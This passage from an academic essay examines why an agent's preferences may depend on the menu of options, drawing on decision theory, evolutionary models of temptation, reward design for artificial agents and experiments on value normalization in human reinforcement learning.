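Broome suggests two rules for deciding whether this distinction is legitimate. His principle of individuation, which resembles Gustafsson's rule for money pumps, treats two outcomes as distinct exactly when a difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other. His requirement of indifference allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between the outcomes unless the distinction makes a preference rational. Under either rule, Maurice's defence depends on whether it is rational to mind looking like a coward in this way.

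Mamou gives the name moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, to the view that rationality is only a matter of consistency, so that any preference is acceptable as long as it fits with the agent's others. Broome argues that a moderate Humean can't use either of these rules, because both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Without the rules, a moderate Humean can't stop the redescriptions, so her demand for consistency excludes nothing.

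James Dreier tried to defend the Humean by asking Maurice what he cares about. Maurice's preferences are rational if he really minds staying at home when he could be in the mountains, but not if he hadn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care about it. As a check, Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, although he could never face that choice.

Mamou objects with a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome, but feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. In her case, Rome needs two descriptions. She has no particular preference for home-instead-of-Rome over skiing, so she fails Dreier's check even though her reason is as good as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes for granted a description of what matters to the agent, and that a separate theory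 must explain where that description comes from.

Broome's principle is easy to apply to the apple. Taking the last one leaves nothing for anyone else, so a considerate person has reason to prefer taking one of two. That makes them different outcomes, so the guest's choices are consistent.

The steak example needs more care. If the diner has to resist a craving while she eats her salad, her meal is less pleasant than the same salad at the bistro, and it is rational to prefer the more pleasant meal. The outcomes therefore differ, but only because of the craving that the steak causes. If she had just eaten, or couldn't read the menu, she would have no craving and no reason to distinguish the salads. The principle also doesn't help the diner who gets 10 from salad and 8 from soup whatever else is available, but still chooses the soup whenever there is a steak. Her two salads are the same outcome,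 so her choices remain inconsistent.

The view succeeds for the tempted diner, but it takes her craving as given. In the original description, her utility is lower when a steak is on the menu. Under the full description, it is lower when she has a craving, which she has when a steak is on the menu. Neither description explains why an agent would be built to feel uncomfortable about a steak it doesn't eat.

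### What a reward function should take from the menu

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually has the form r(s, a), where s is the state, meaning the description of the agent's situation, and a is the action. The designer of an artificial agent can include the menu A in the state. Any choice-set-dependent utility u(x, A) then becomes an ordinary reward function with a larger state, and it violates no consistency axiom.

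Including the whole menu in each option's description is impractical. With ten dishes, a classical reward function has ten numbers to set. Letting each dish's value differ across the 1,013 possible menus of two or more dishes raises that to 5,110. A single feature such as "this is the last one", with a fixed penalty, adds only one number to the original ten. The designer therefore has to decide which features of the menu should count.

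Features that only carry information usually belong in the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot orders dinner for Luce and Raiffa's diner. It already infers from the frog's legs on the menu that the kitchen is probably good, and it values the steak at 8.9. If the designer also adds a bonus of 2 for steak whenever frog's legs are on the menu, the steak's value rises to 10.9. That is higher than the value of a steak from a kitchen known to be good, because the robot has counted the same evidence twice. Such a bonus could help only if the robot couldn't draw the inference properly itself.

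Better information doesn't make norms redundant, however. If the designer wants a robot to be considerate when it fetches fruit for a guest, the number of apples left in the basket should affect what it does. She can write this as a penalty that the guest's hunger could outweigh, or as a prohibition that holds however hungry the guest is.

There is no such reason to include the uneaten steak in the reward. A designer can't justify a penalty for it by pointing to the robot's discomfort, because the uneaten steak doesn't affect the robot until she adds the penalty. She would have to show that the robot achieves her own objective better with the penalty than without it.

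## The view that the dependence corrects for poor information

Samuelson and Swinkels describe natural selection as the designer of an agent that succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. The agent estimates its chances of success badly, and its mistakes about a steak on the table differ from its mistakes about a steak it would have to hunt for. Making the agent feel worse when it leaves a visible steak uneaten corrects some of its mistakes at the table without affecting its decisions about hunting, so it serves the designer's objective better.

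### An agent that trusts all its information equally

In the model, the agent's only decision is whether to accept an option such as a meal. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. Accepting may be dangerous when a jealous rival is guarding the food, and rejecting may be dangerous during a drought. If p and q never varied, the designer could simply reward whichever action was better.

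The agent can't observe p or q directly, so it estimates each from a signal. It uses the same rule, φ, for both, and a higher signal always gives a higher estimate. Suppose the signal about p is accurate and the signal about q is pure noise. An agent that knew this would trust the first signal and ignore the second, but this agent converts a signal of 0.7 into the same estimate in either case.

The agent gets utility 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an extra y from accepting, whether or not it succeeds. Accepting is therefore worth φ(signal about p) + y to it, and rejecting is worth φ(signal about q). Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, and let Δ = p − q be the true difference. The agent accepts when

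δ + y > 0.

The designer's objective requires it to accept when Δ > 0, and the designer can adjust only y.

### Why the best y corrects the error at the point of indifference

Suppose the designer raises y slightly. An agent that strongly favours one option will still choose it, so the change matters only when the agent was almost indifferent, with δ close to −y. If accepting is better on average in those cases, the increase helps, and if accepting is worse, it does harm. At the best y, the two options must therefore be equally good on average whenever the agent is indifferent:

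E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

This is Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1. It assumes that the average true difference never falls as the agent's estimate rises.

For a perfect processor, the true difference is on average equal to the agent's estimate, so E[Δ | δ = t] = t for every t, and the best y is 0. Such an agent would eat only because it understood that eating helps it survive. A taste for food would sometimes make it eat when it shouldn't. An imperfect processor usually does better with a nonzero y, and Samuelson and Swinkels take people's enjoyment of food and sex as a sign that people process information imperfectly.

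The best y can increase the agent's average error instead of offsetting it. Suppose that when the agent estimates the difference at δ, the true difference is on average 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its estimate is typically 0.4, the agent overrates the option, because the true difference is then only 0.3 on average. This error is harmless because accepting is still right. But the two options are equal on average when the agent thinks accepting is worse by 0.2, so the best y is 0.2. This pushes the agent further towards an option it already overrates.

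If the agent's estimates were less informative, so that the true difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1 and the agent would always accept. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking. People have some control over blinking, but the urge overrides them within seconds, presumably because they rarely have a good reason to hold off.

Their second example shows how to calculate y. The probability p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The rule φ leaves signals unchanged. If δ = t and t is negative, the signal about q is higher than p by −t, so p must lie between 0 and 1 + t. If t is positive, p lies between t and 1. Either way, p averages (1 + t)/2, and

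E[Δ | δ = t] = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2.

This is zero when t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

The model implies that the agent succeeds 50% of the time with y = 0 and 52.5% of the time with y = 1/3. If it ignored the noise and knew that q was 1/3, it would succeed 55.6% of the time. Always accepting would also give 50%, so with y = 0 the agent gains nothing from knowing p exactly.

Changing φ wouldn't help the agent with y = 0, because under any increasing φ it accepts when its signal about p is higher than its signal about q. Samuelson and Swinkels show that y = 0 is best if a signal of a given size indicates the same average chance of success whether it is about p or q. That condition fails here, because a signal of 0.9 indicates a 90% chance if it is about p but a one-in-three chance if it is about q.

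The agent may need a correction even if it is right about both options on average. In another of their examples, q is always 1/4, and the agent's signal about q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. The agent observes p exactly, and p also averages 1/4 but is usually low and occasionally very high. When the agent is indifferent between the options, p must be below 1/2 and averages only about 0.18. The designer should therefore discourage the option slightly. Solving the condition numerically gives a best y of about −0.06.

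### One taste for two situations

Suppose the agent sometimes has to decide whether to hunt for a steak, and at other times has one in front of it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, hunting conditions changed quickly during human evolution, but people could observe the changes. The risk of famine was much more stable, and nobody could learn from a run of good years that the next one would be good too. An agent was therefore more likely to be right when it thought a hunt was unwise than when it thought it could safely pass up a steak.

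A single taste for steak can't suit both situations. If y is high, the agent eats the steak on the table but also goes on hunts it should avoid, while if y is low, it avoids those hunts but passes up steaks it should eat. A separate utility for each way of getting food would solve this, but the ways change too fast for natural selection to set one for each. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore assume that accepting is worth the same y in both situations.

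At the table, though, the designer can use the sight and smell of the steak. They call an option salient if the agent senses its presence so reliably that the designer can tie a reward to it, whatever the agent believes. A sizzling steak is salient, while one in a grocer's freezer isn't. Let z be the utility of rejecting a salient option. Apart from the 1 for success, the agent's utilities are then:

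| | Hunt | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | y | y |
| Reject | 0 | z |

Accepting earns y more than rejecting in the hunt and y − z more at the table, so the designer can adjust the two differences separately. A negative z penalises the agent for leaving the steak on the table, but not for staying at home instead of hunting.

Write Δ₁ and δ₁ for the true and estimated differences in the hunt, and Δ₂ and δ₂ for those at the table. Proposition 2 is that z = 0 is optimal if and only if some number t* satisfies

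E[Δ₁ | δ₁ = t*] = E[Δ₂ | δ₂ = t*] = 0.

Setting y = 0.2 corrects both decisions if, both in the hunt and at the table, the agent's two options are really equal when it thinks accepting is worse by 0.2. If this gap differs between the two, the designer can set y to suit the hunt and use z to correct the remaining error at the table.

The proposition compares errors only where the agent is indifferent, so an agent could know much less about steaks on the table than about hunting and still need no z. But since its information about the two situations comes from different sources, its errors at indifference would match only by coincidence. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore expect most agents that process information imperfectly to benefit from choice-set dependence.

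### What the penalty gains the designer

In Samuelson and Swinkels's fourth example, rejecting leads to success half the time, but the agent's signal about this is noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent observes exactly how likely accepting is to succeed. That chance is equally likely to be anything from 1/8 to 1 in the hunt, and from 3/8 to 3/4 at the table. Accepting succeeds 56.25% of the time on average in both situations, but the range is wider in the hunt, so the agent gains more there from knowing the actual figure.

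The calculation follows the earlier one. In the hunt, when the agent is indifferent, the chance of success from accepting is equally likely to be anything from 1/8 to 1 − y. The average of that range has to be 1/2, so 1 − y = 7/8 and y = 1/8. At the table, the range is from 3/8 to 1 − (y − z), so 1 − (y − z) = 5/8, which gives y − z = 3/8 and z = −1/4.

The designer's gain from z depends on how often each situation arises. The success rates below are calculated from the model. The last column is for the case where the two situations are equally frequent.

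| Utilities | Hunt | Table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0, z = 0 | 59.9% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Best single y (about 0.27), z = 0 | 59.9% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| y = 1/8, z = −1/4 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 58.4% |
| Agent knows both probabilities | 64.3% | 58.3% | 61.3% |

With the penalty, the agent does 0.3 percentage points better than it does with the best single y, but still almost 3 points worse than an agent that knows both probabilities. The best single y, 0.27, is too high for the hunt and too low for the table, and in the hunt it does no better than y = 0.

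A gain of 0.3 points could still matter under natural selection. If each success leads to the same number of offspring, agents with the penalty multiply about 0.5% faster per generation than agents with the best single y. If the two groups start out equal in number, the agents with the penalty would outnumber the others by about 15 to 1 after 500 generations. A designer who builds one agent for one job would have much less reason to add the penalty.

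z can also have the opposite sign. Samuelson and Swinkels change the example so that accepting is worse than rejecting on average, with a chance of success between 0 and 7/8 in the hunt and between 1/4 and 5/8 at the table. The best utilities are then y = −1/8 and z = 1/4, so the agent dislikes the option and enjoys turning it down when it is in view.

The success rates depend only on y − z at the table, so they don't show that the agent has to feel worse for refusing. An extra 1/4 for eating the steak on the table, with nothing for refusing it, would lead to the same choices. The model explains the difference part of a menu's effect. The level part comes from assuming that accepting is worth the same y in both situations, so only the utility of refusing can be adjusted.

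There is some reason to accept this assumption in the case of hunting. A successful hunter also ends up with a steak in front of him, so an extra reward for eating a visible steak would encourage him to hunt. A penalty for refusing a visible steak wouldn't encourage him to hunt, but it would give an agent that foresaw the penalty a reason to stay away from the table.

### When the effect should be strong

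If z corrects for poor information, it should be larger when the agent knows less about the option in view than about the option out of sight. Samuelson and Swinkels's fifth example supports this. Rejecting succeeds one time in six, and in both situations the chance that accepting succeeds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All the agent's signals are noise except the one about hunting, which gives the true chance of success with probability γ and is noise otherwise.

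At the table, the agent has no useful information and accepting succeeds half the time on average, so the agent should always accept. This requires y − z to be at least 1. In the hunt, the condition in Proposition 1 gives y = 2/(3γ) when γ is at least 2/3. For lower γ, the agent should always accept in the hunt too.

| Reliability of the hunting signal (γ) | Best y | Smallest penalty for refusing at the table |
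|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

As the hunting signal improves, the designer relies more on the agent's judgement about hunting, and so needs a larger penalty to make the agent eat the steak on the table. The gain in success is again small. With γ = 1 and equally frequent situations, the success rate in the model is about 50.15% with the penalty and 50% with the best single y.

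Samuelson and Swinkels also show that the pattern can fail. In their sixth example, rejecting always has a 1/4 chance of success, and the signal about it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. At the table, the chance of success from accepting is also equally likely to be anything in that range, and the agent observes it exactly. When the agent is indifferent, that chance averages 1/4, so no correction is needed. In the hunt, the chance is usually low but occasionally very high, as in the example where the best y was about −0.06, and the best y is the same here. For y and z to cancel at the table, z must also be about −0.06.

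The agent has relatively better information in the hunt, yet the hunt is where its decisions need correcting. Predicting the size of z would require knowing how the agent errs when it is close to indifferent, as well as how much it knows overall.

Samuelson and Swinkels still expect z to be negative in most cases where the option is attractive, so the agent experiences it as temptation. One reason is that people probably know more about how to get food or sex than about the reproductive benefits, and food or a partner is more often in view when people are deciding whether to consume than when they are deciding whether to pursue. The other is that natural selection also shapes what people find salient, and making an option salient helps most when people have poor information about it. Both reasons are plausible, but Samuelson and Swinkels don't measure how well people, or their ancestors,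 judged either kind of decision.

They apply a related argument to fears. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp kills a person one time in 1,000 and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but someone who eats it will probably fall ill and stop. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings, and learns nothing from the ones she survives. A strong fear of snakes is therefore more useful than a strong fear of mushrooms, even if it persists when someone tells her the swamp is safe.

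A person who knows this has reason to treat her feelings as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels think discomfort about a business deal is probably informative, because judging whom to trust has mattered throughout human evolution. They give less weight to an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, since most people no longer face the famines that made it useful.

### Building the designer's knowledge into the reward

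Other theorists explain the enjoyment of food without making it depend on rejected options. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual facing gambles whose odds it can learn only by trying them. He shows that if its utility reflects its expected rate of producing offspring, it can adapt quickly to odds that none of its ancestors encountered. It can do this with a simple rule of thumb, without holding any beliefs about probabilities.

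Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example of why it shouldn't just count its offspring. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that tries each once, adopts the one that did better and flips a coin if they tie will adopt A with probability

4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3.

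An individual that experiments therefore settles on the worse option a third of the time, and experimenters go on to average 14/9 offspring. An individual with an inborn preference for A always chooses the better option and averages 5/3. Its preference reflects the results of far more trials than one individual could carry out.

An inborn taste also lets the individual use its own knowledge of where food is. Robson and Robalino's foraging model extends this idea to a balanced diet, where the ancestors' experience is about how a mix of foods affects the number of offspring.

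In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson work out how much weight each kind of knowledge should get. In their simplest case, the individual chooses an amount x, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and an unknown ideal. Suppose its ancestors' experience points to 10 and its own information points to 4, and the ancestors' experience is three times as precise. The best estimate of the ideal is then

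0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

The individual will choose 8.5 if its utility is its fitness minus 3(x − 10)². It doesn't need to know why it likes amounts close to 10. When it maximises its expected utility using its own information, it makes the same choice as an individual with both sources of information. In general, if the ancestral information should get a share λ of the weight in the combined estimate, the added term is multiplied by λ/(1 − λ).

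Rayo and Robson's result is better than any in Samuelson and Swinkels's fourth example, where the best utilities still left the agent almost 3 points short of full knowledge. One reason is that Rayo and Robson's individual interprets its own information correctly and lacks only the designer's information, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels's agent also misinterprets the information it has. Adding a constant to the utility of accepting can't correct that misinterpretation, because the right adjustment differs from one signal to the next.

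Rayo and Robson's utility function does not depend on the rejected options, so a designer can build its knowledge into a reward without choice-set dependence. They allow a separate adjustment for each action. A hiker on Baffin Island, they suggest, fears polar bears more than rivers, even though the many rivers she has to cross are more dangerous overall. Natural selection has built precise information about animals with fangs and claws into her fears, but her own judgment is often a better guide to whether to cross a particular river. Choice-set dependence becomes useful if the designer has to use the same adjustment in situations where the agent's information differs in quality.

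### Whether utility still tracks fitness

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility fills gaps in an agent's predictions. They object to the further claim, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels and to Rayo and Robson, that an action's utility is unrelated to its fitness. They point out that this doesn't follow, because if people underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm from bad ones, the utility that fills the gaps will be positive for good actions and negative for bad ones.

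That argument is sound, but it rebuts a claim that the economists don't clearly make. Samuelson and Swinkels write that a choice with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and they aren't surprised that people have a strong urge to eat certain foods. In the 2014 abstract of their paper, Rayo and Robson reject the view that the strength of a preference is proportional to its contribution to fitness, and say that the strength depends on the individual's ignorance. Utility can still be correlated with fitness without being proportional to it.

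Korb and Brumley tested their view in a simulation. They placed 40 agents at random on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, with opposite edges joined. Each agent had an inherited utility y for one of two actions and chose that action when the action's estimated advantage plus y was positive. A successful agent produced one offspring in a neighbouring cell, if the cell was free, with small random changes to any evolving traits. They ran each setting 30 times for 501 steps and replaced any run in which the population died out.

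In their first experiment, Korb and Brumley let y evolve while the agents' estimates stayed fixed, and measured the correlation across individuals between y and the number of offspring.

| True chances (p, q) | Estimated chances | Mean correlation, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.20 | −0.0125 ± 0.0063 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.0002 ± 0.0067 |
| 0.20, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.14 | +0.0120 ± 0.0074 |

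They conclude that the correlation is negative when agents overestimate the action and positive when they underestimate it. Both correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero, but even the larger one accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation between individuals. The correlations also have a simpler explanation. In the top row the action is the worse option, so agents with a high enough y choose it and have fewer offspring. In the bottom row it is the better option, so agents with a high y have more. The agents in the bottom row correctly estimate the difference between the two chances as 0.05, so y has no error to correct in their choice.

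Korb and Brumley's measurement also doesn't test the disputed claim, which is about whether fitter actions carry more utility. They compared individuals with different utilities for the same action.

Their second experiment varied whether utility or prediction began to evolve first. They suspect that feelings guided animals before prediction did, because feelings are quick and need no memory. When the agents' initial estimates were too low, the average y reached 0.838 if utility began evolving 150 steps before prediction, but only 0.402 if the order was reversed. Utility also had more time to evolve when it began first, which may explain some of the difference.

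Another result from this experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that the dependence exactly corrects for poor information. Agents whose estimates were accurate from the start and never changed still evolved an average y of 0.737, although they had nothing to correct. Since p and q stay fixed throughout each run, any y large enough to make the agent choose the better action works equally well. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial. The simulation also has no signals, no rule for interpreting them and no second situation, so it can't show whether a penalty for rejecting a salient option would evolve.

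### How much depends on the single rule

Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that their result depends on an unrealistic assumption, that the agent uses one rule for all signals. If the agent knew how reliable each signal was and could apply Bayes' rule to it, the designer would only need to reward success. They defend the assumption by arguing that tastes are much easier to inherit than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the effects of vitamin A are. An inborn understanding of those effects would require far more changes to the brain. They also note that basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people know about nutrition would take thousands.

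This makes it plausible that people are born without accurate beliefs about everything that affects reproduction, but the fourth example depends on a much stronger restriction. The agent must use the same rule for signals about accepting the option and signals about rejecting it. Its only mistake is to trust the signal about rejecting, which is worthless. With a separate rule for that signal, the agent could ignore it, always put the chance of success from rejecting at one half, and succeed 61.3% of the time with y = 0 and z = 0. It wouldn't need to distinguish the hunt from the table. The agent loses 4 percentage points by using a single rule, and the two utilities together recover only 1.1 of them.

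The fifth example holds up better. If the hunting signal is always accurate and the agent knows that rejecting succeeds one time in six, it should hunt only when the signal is above 1/6. At the table its signal is noise, so it should always eat. A rule that treats signals about accepting the same way in both situations can't produce both decisions. With the best single y, the agent always accepts and succeeds half the time. With y = 0 and a penalty of 1/6 for refusing at the table, it succeeds 51.4% of the time in the hunt and 50% at the table, for an average of 50.7%. The penalty helps more here than it did when the agent also misjudged the chance of success from rejecting.

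The general result allows more than one rule, but it requires that the sight of a steak can change what the agent wants and not how it interprets its information. This requirement is harder to defend, because the designer could use the same cue for either purpose. In the fourth example, the designer could add 1/4 to the agent's estimate of its chance of success from eating whenever the steak is on the table. This would produce exactly the same choices as the penalty of 1/4 for refusing. The agent would be too optimistic about eating but would feel no worse for leaving the steak. Like the penalty, this adjustment requires only one number and no knowledge of nutrition.

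*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* suggests that natural selection may have influenced several components of human decision making, not just preferences, either separately or together.

Impatience is another possible correction. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may have evolved to discount the future heavily relative to the present for the same reason they evolved choice-set dependence. At the table, the pleasure of eating is immediate and the effect on survival comes later, while in a hunt both come later. If the agent counts everything in the future at a third of its value, a y of 1/8 has three times as much influence at the table as in the hunt. That gives the 3/8 and 1/8 needed in the fourth example, with z = 0.

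Samuelson and Swinkels cite the common advice that dieters shouldn't go to the grocery store hungry as evidence for salience over impatience. The food is for later days, so a preference for immediate pleasure doesn't easily explain why hunger in the shop should matter. They argue that hunger makes the differences between foods more salient. This evidence is anecdotal, and a hungry shopper may instead be bad at predicting what she'll want tomorrow.

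## The view that the dependence follows from limited capacity

The value an agent assigns to an option can also depend on the menu because the agent can't represent or calculate values precisely. Its neurons may have a maximum firing rate, for example, or its arithmetic may be only approximate, and a sensible way of working within such limits can make one option's value depend on the others. On this view, the dependence doesn't require a penalty for passing up an option such as steak.

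### Rescaling rewards to fit a limited range

Suppose a neuron signals the size of a reward by firing between 0 and 100 times a second, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If this range has to cover every reward from nothing to €1, 10 cents raises the firing rate by only 10. An agent that compares one reading for 10 cents with one for nothing ranks them wrongly 24% of the time. If the neuron instead uses its whole range for the rewards currently on offer, and the largest is 10 cents, 10 cents raises the rate by 100 and the agent almost never makes a mistake.

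The efficient-coding argument, as summarised in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), is that the brain has a limited number of neurons with limited firing rates, so responding to rewards in relative terms can make the signal clearer against the noise. But this makes it harder to compare rewards from different contexts. If a neuron fires 100 times a second for 10 cents in one context and for €1 in another, an agent that remembers only the firing rates has to guess which reward was larger.

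Researchers have mainly considered two rules for the rescaling. Divisive normalization divides a reward R by the sum of all the rewards in its context:

R / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ).

Range normalization uses the reward's position between the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

(R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin).

Under range normalization, an option that pays 50 points has a value of (50 − 14)/(50 − 14) = 1 if the only alternative pays 14, and (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5 if the alternatives pay 14 and 86. An agent that learned about one 50-point option in each context and then had to choose between them would prefer the one that was the best in its context, although both pay the same. Divisive normalization leads to the same preference, but the two rules differ in how they change the value of the best option when a third option is added to its context.

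| Rewards in the context | Option | Divisive value | Range value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 14, 86 | 86 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 86 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

With positive rewards, neither rule reverses the ranking of two options on the same menu, but both change the gap between them. Under the range rule, adding an 86-point option to a menu of 14 and 50 halves the gap between the original two. In the usual model of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the gap, so if the agent favoured 50 over 14 by 55 to 1 before the addition, the odds fall to about 7 to 1. This change in the odds violates IIA, even though the agent still prefers 50 to 14.

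Range normalization also discards most of the information the agent would need to choose between menus. It assigns a value of 1 to the best option on every menu, so an agent that kept only the rescaled values would have no reason to prefer a menu of 14 and 86 to a menu of 14 and 50.

### Testing options outside their original menus

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) looked for these errors in 60 people. The learning phase used four fixed pairs of abstract symbols. Participants chose repeatedly between the two symbols in a pair and learned by trial and error which was better. They could win €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and could lose those amounts in the other two. In the winning pairs, the better symbol paid off 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. In the losing pairs, the better symbol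 lost money 25% of the time and the worse one 75%.

Participants then took a transfer test, in which they chose between symbols from all the pairs without seeing the results. The better 10-cent symbol had earned an average of 7.5 cents per choice, and the worse €1 symbol 25 cents. Yet participants chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the trials that included it and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They also tended to prefer the better symbol from the 10-cent losing pair, which cost 2.5 cents on average, to the worse symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, which earned 2.5 cents.

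Complete rescaling would have made the size of the stakes irrelevant, but participants rescaled only partly. The best-fitting model averaged the original and rescaled rewards with about equal weight, which is enough to produce the mistake. With equal weights, a 10-cent win counts as 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and a €1 win counts as 1. The better 10-cent symbol is then worth 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41, while the worse €1 symbol is worth 0.25. In this calculation, any weight above about 0.26 on the rescaled reward reverses the preference.

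The participants who rescaled more did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the transfer test. Efficient coding predicts both results, since rescaling makes small rewards easier to tell apart within their own context but harder to compare with rewards from other contexts.

These results don't show which rule people use, because the two rules make similar predictions when every menu has two options. To distinguish them, Bavard and Palminteri's *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) varied both the number of options and the range of rewards in eight experiments with 500 people. In the basic version, 50 participants learned about four sets of symbols with the average payoffs shown in the table above. They saw each set 45 times, and after every choice they saw the payoff of every symbol in the set. They then chose between all 45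 possible pairs of the ten symbols, four times each, with no feedback.

The results clearly contradicted divisive normalization, which implies that participants should choose the best symbol from a set of three less often than an equally good symbol from a set of two. Participants chose it slightly more often. The results also contradicted the assumption that people simply learn the payoffs, because participants chose the 50-point symbol from the set {14, 50, 86} less often than the 50-point symbols that had been the best in their sets.

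Range normalization came closer, but it gives the 86-point symbols and the best 50-point symbols the same value of 1, and participants chose the 86-point symbols more often. It also puts the middle symbol of a set halfway between the other two, while participants treated it as hardly better than the worst. Bavard and Palminteri improved the fit by raising the range value to a power that averaged about 3. A middle symbol with a range value of 0.5 is then worth about 0.13.

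The power describes the undervaluation but doesn't explain it. Participants had chosen the middle symbols on only about 7% of the learning trials, so Bavard and Palminteri ran two more experiments, each with 100 people. In some sets, the best symbol was visible but unavailable on half or three-quarters of the trials. Participants therefore chose the middle symbol much more often, and afterwards they valued it at about the level the range rule predicts. Although participants saw a symbol's payoffs whether or not they chose it, how much they valued it depended partly on how often they had chosen it. A plain range rule doesn't include this effect.

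Participants also rated each symbol's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. Their rating of a 50-point symbol depended on whether it had been the best or the middle one in its set, and choices simulated from the ratings closely matched the real ones. So the context affected people's beliefs about the payoffs as well as their choices.

### Goals and repeated choices as rival explanations

Molinaro and Collins explain similar data without rescaling. They suggest that people enjoy reaching a goal, and that in these tasks the goal is to pick the best option available. Someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then finds out that the shop also has pistachio, which she likes more, is less satisfied because she has missed the best flavour. In their model, the reward that a person learns from is

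ω × G + (1 − ω) × R,

where R is the payoff, G is 1 if she got the best outcome on the menu and 0 if she didn't, and ω is the weight she gives to the goal.

Suppose the points are divided by 100 and ω is 0.5. A 50-point option is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it is the best on its menu, but 0.25 if the menu also has an 86-point option. On the menu {14, 50, 86}, the three options are worth 0.07, 0.25 and 0.93. The middle option's value is much closer to the worst option's than to the best option's, as it was for Bavard and Palminteri's participants, and the model produces this pattern without an extra exponent.

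Molinaro and Collins fitted their model to seven data sets. The largest came from an earlier study of 800 people. One question in its test phase offered a choice between the worse option of one pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better option of another, worth 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable option only 42% of the time. The goal model best described 34% of the participants, range normalization 19%, and simpler or mixed models the rest. The goal model also did better than range normalization in a new preregistered experiment and in a replication.

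If the goal model is right, the transfer errors aren't necessarily a sign of limited capacity. A person with perfect memory and perfect arithmetic could still enjoy picking the best option on a menu, and would learn to like the options that had given her that pleasure.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a still simpler explanation, that people come to favour whatever they have often chosen before. Suppose one symbol gives a reward 70% of the time and always appears with a symbol that gives one 50% of the time. Another symbol also gives a reward 70% of the time, but its partner does so only 20% of the time. The second pair is easier to learn, so people choose its better symbol more often. When the two 70% symbols are offered together, people may prefer the one from the second pair out of habit. To form this preference,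 they don't need to know the range of rewards in either pair or what the rejected symbol would have given.

Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people. They also reanalysed six published data sets with another 350 people, including data from both studies by Bavard and her co-authors. A model that combined ordinary learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices fitted the data better than the normalization models and the goal model. People also gave higher ratings to the options they had chosen more often, and were less uncertain about them.

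Repetition explains why making people choose the middle symbol raised its value, but it explains another result from the same two experiments less well. The best symbol was available on half the trials in one experiment and a quarter in the other, so participants chose it at very different rates, yet the valuations were almost identical. Wagner and colleagues also reanalysed these experiments and still found that their model fitted best, but they limit their conclusion to stable environments.

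If they are right, the rejected options matter only indirectly, because the menu determines what a person chooses and those choices then determine what she likes. Wagner and colleagues note that repeating past choices may save mental effort, so the dependence could still result from limited capacity, though of a different kind from a neuron's limited firing rate.

The dispute isn't settled. The more recent *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* still assumes range normalization. Its model averages an outcome's position in the range of the current trial with its position in the range of all trials. With equal weights and an overall range of 14 to 86, a 50-point outcome is worth 0.75 when the alternative is 14, and 0.5 when the alternatives are 14 and 86. This preserves some information about how good a menu is, because the best outcome is worth 1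 in {14, 86} but only 0.75 in {14, 50}.

### Learning only which option was best

The limit may be in the feedback the agent receives. In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater consider an agent that never observes how good an option is. After each decision it learns only which option on that menu was best, and it has to infer what it likes from a history of such results. This is called relative value inference.

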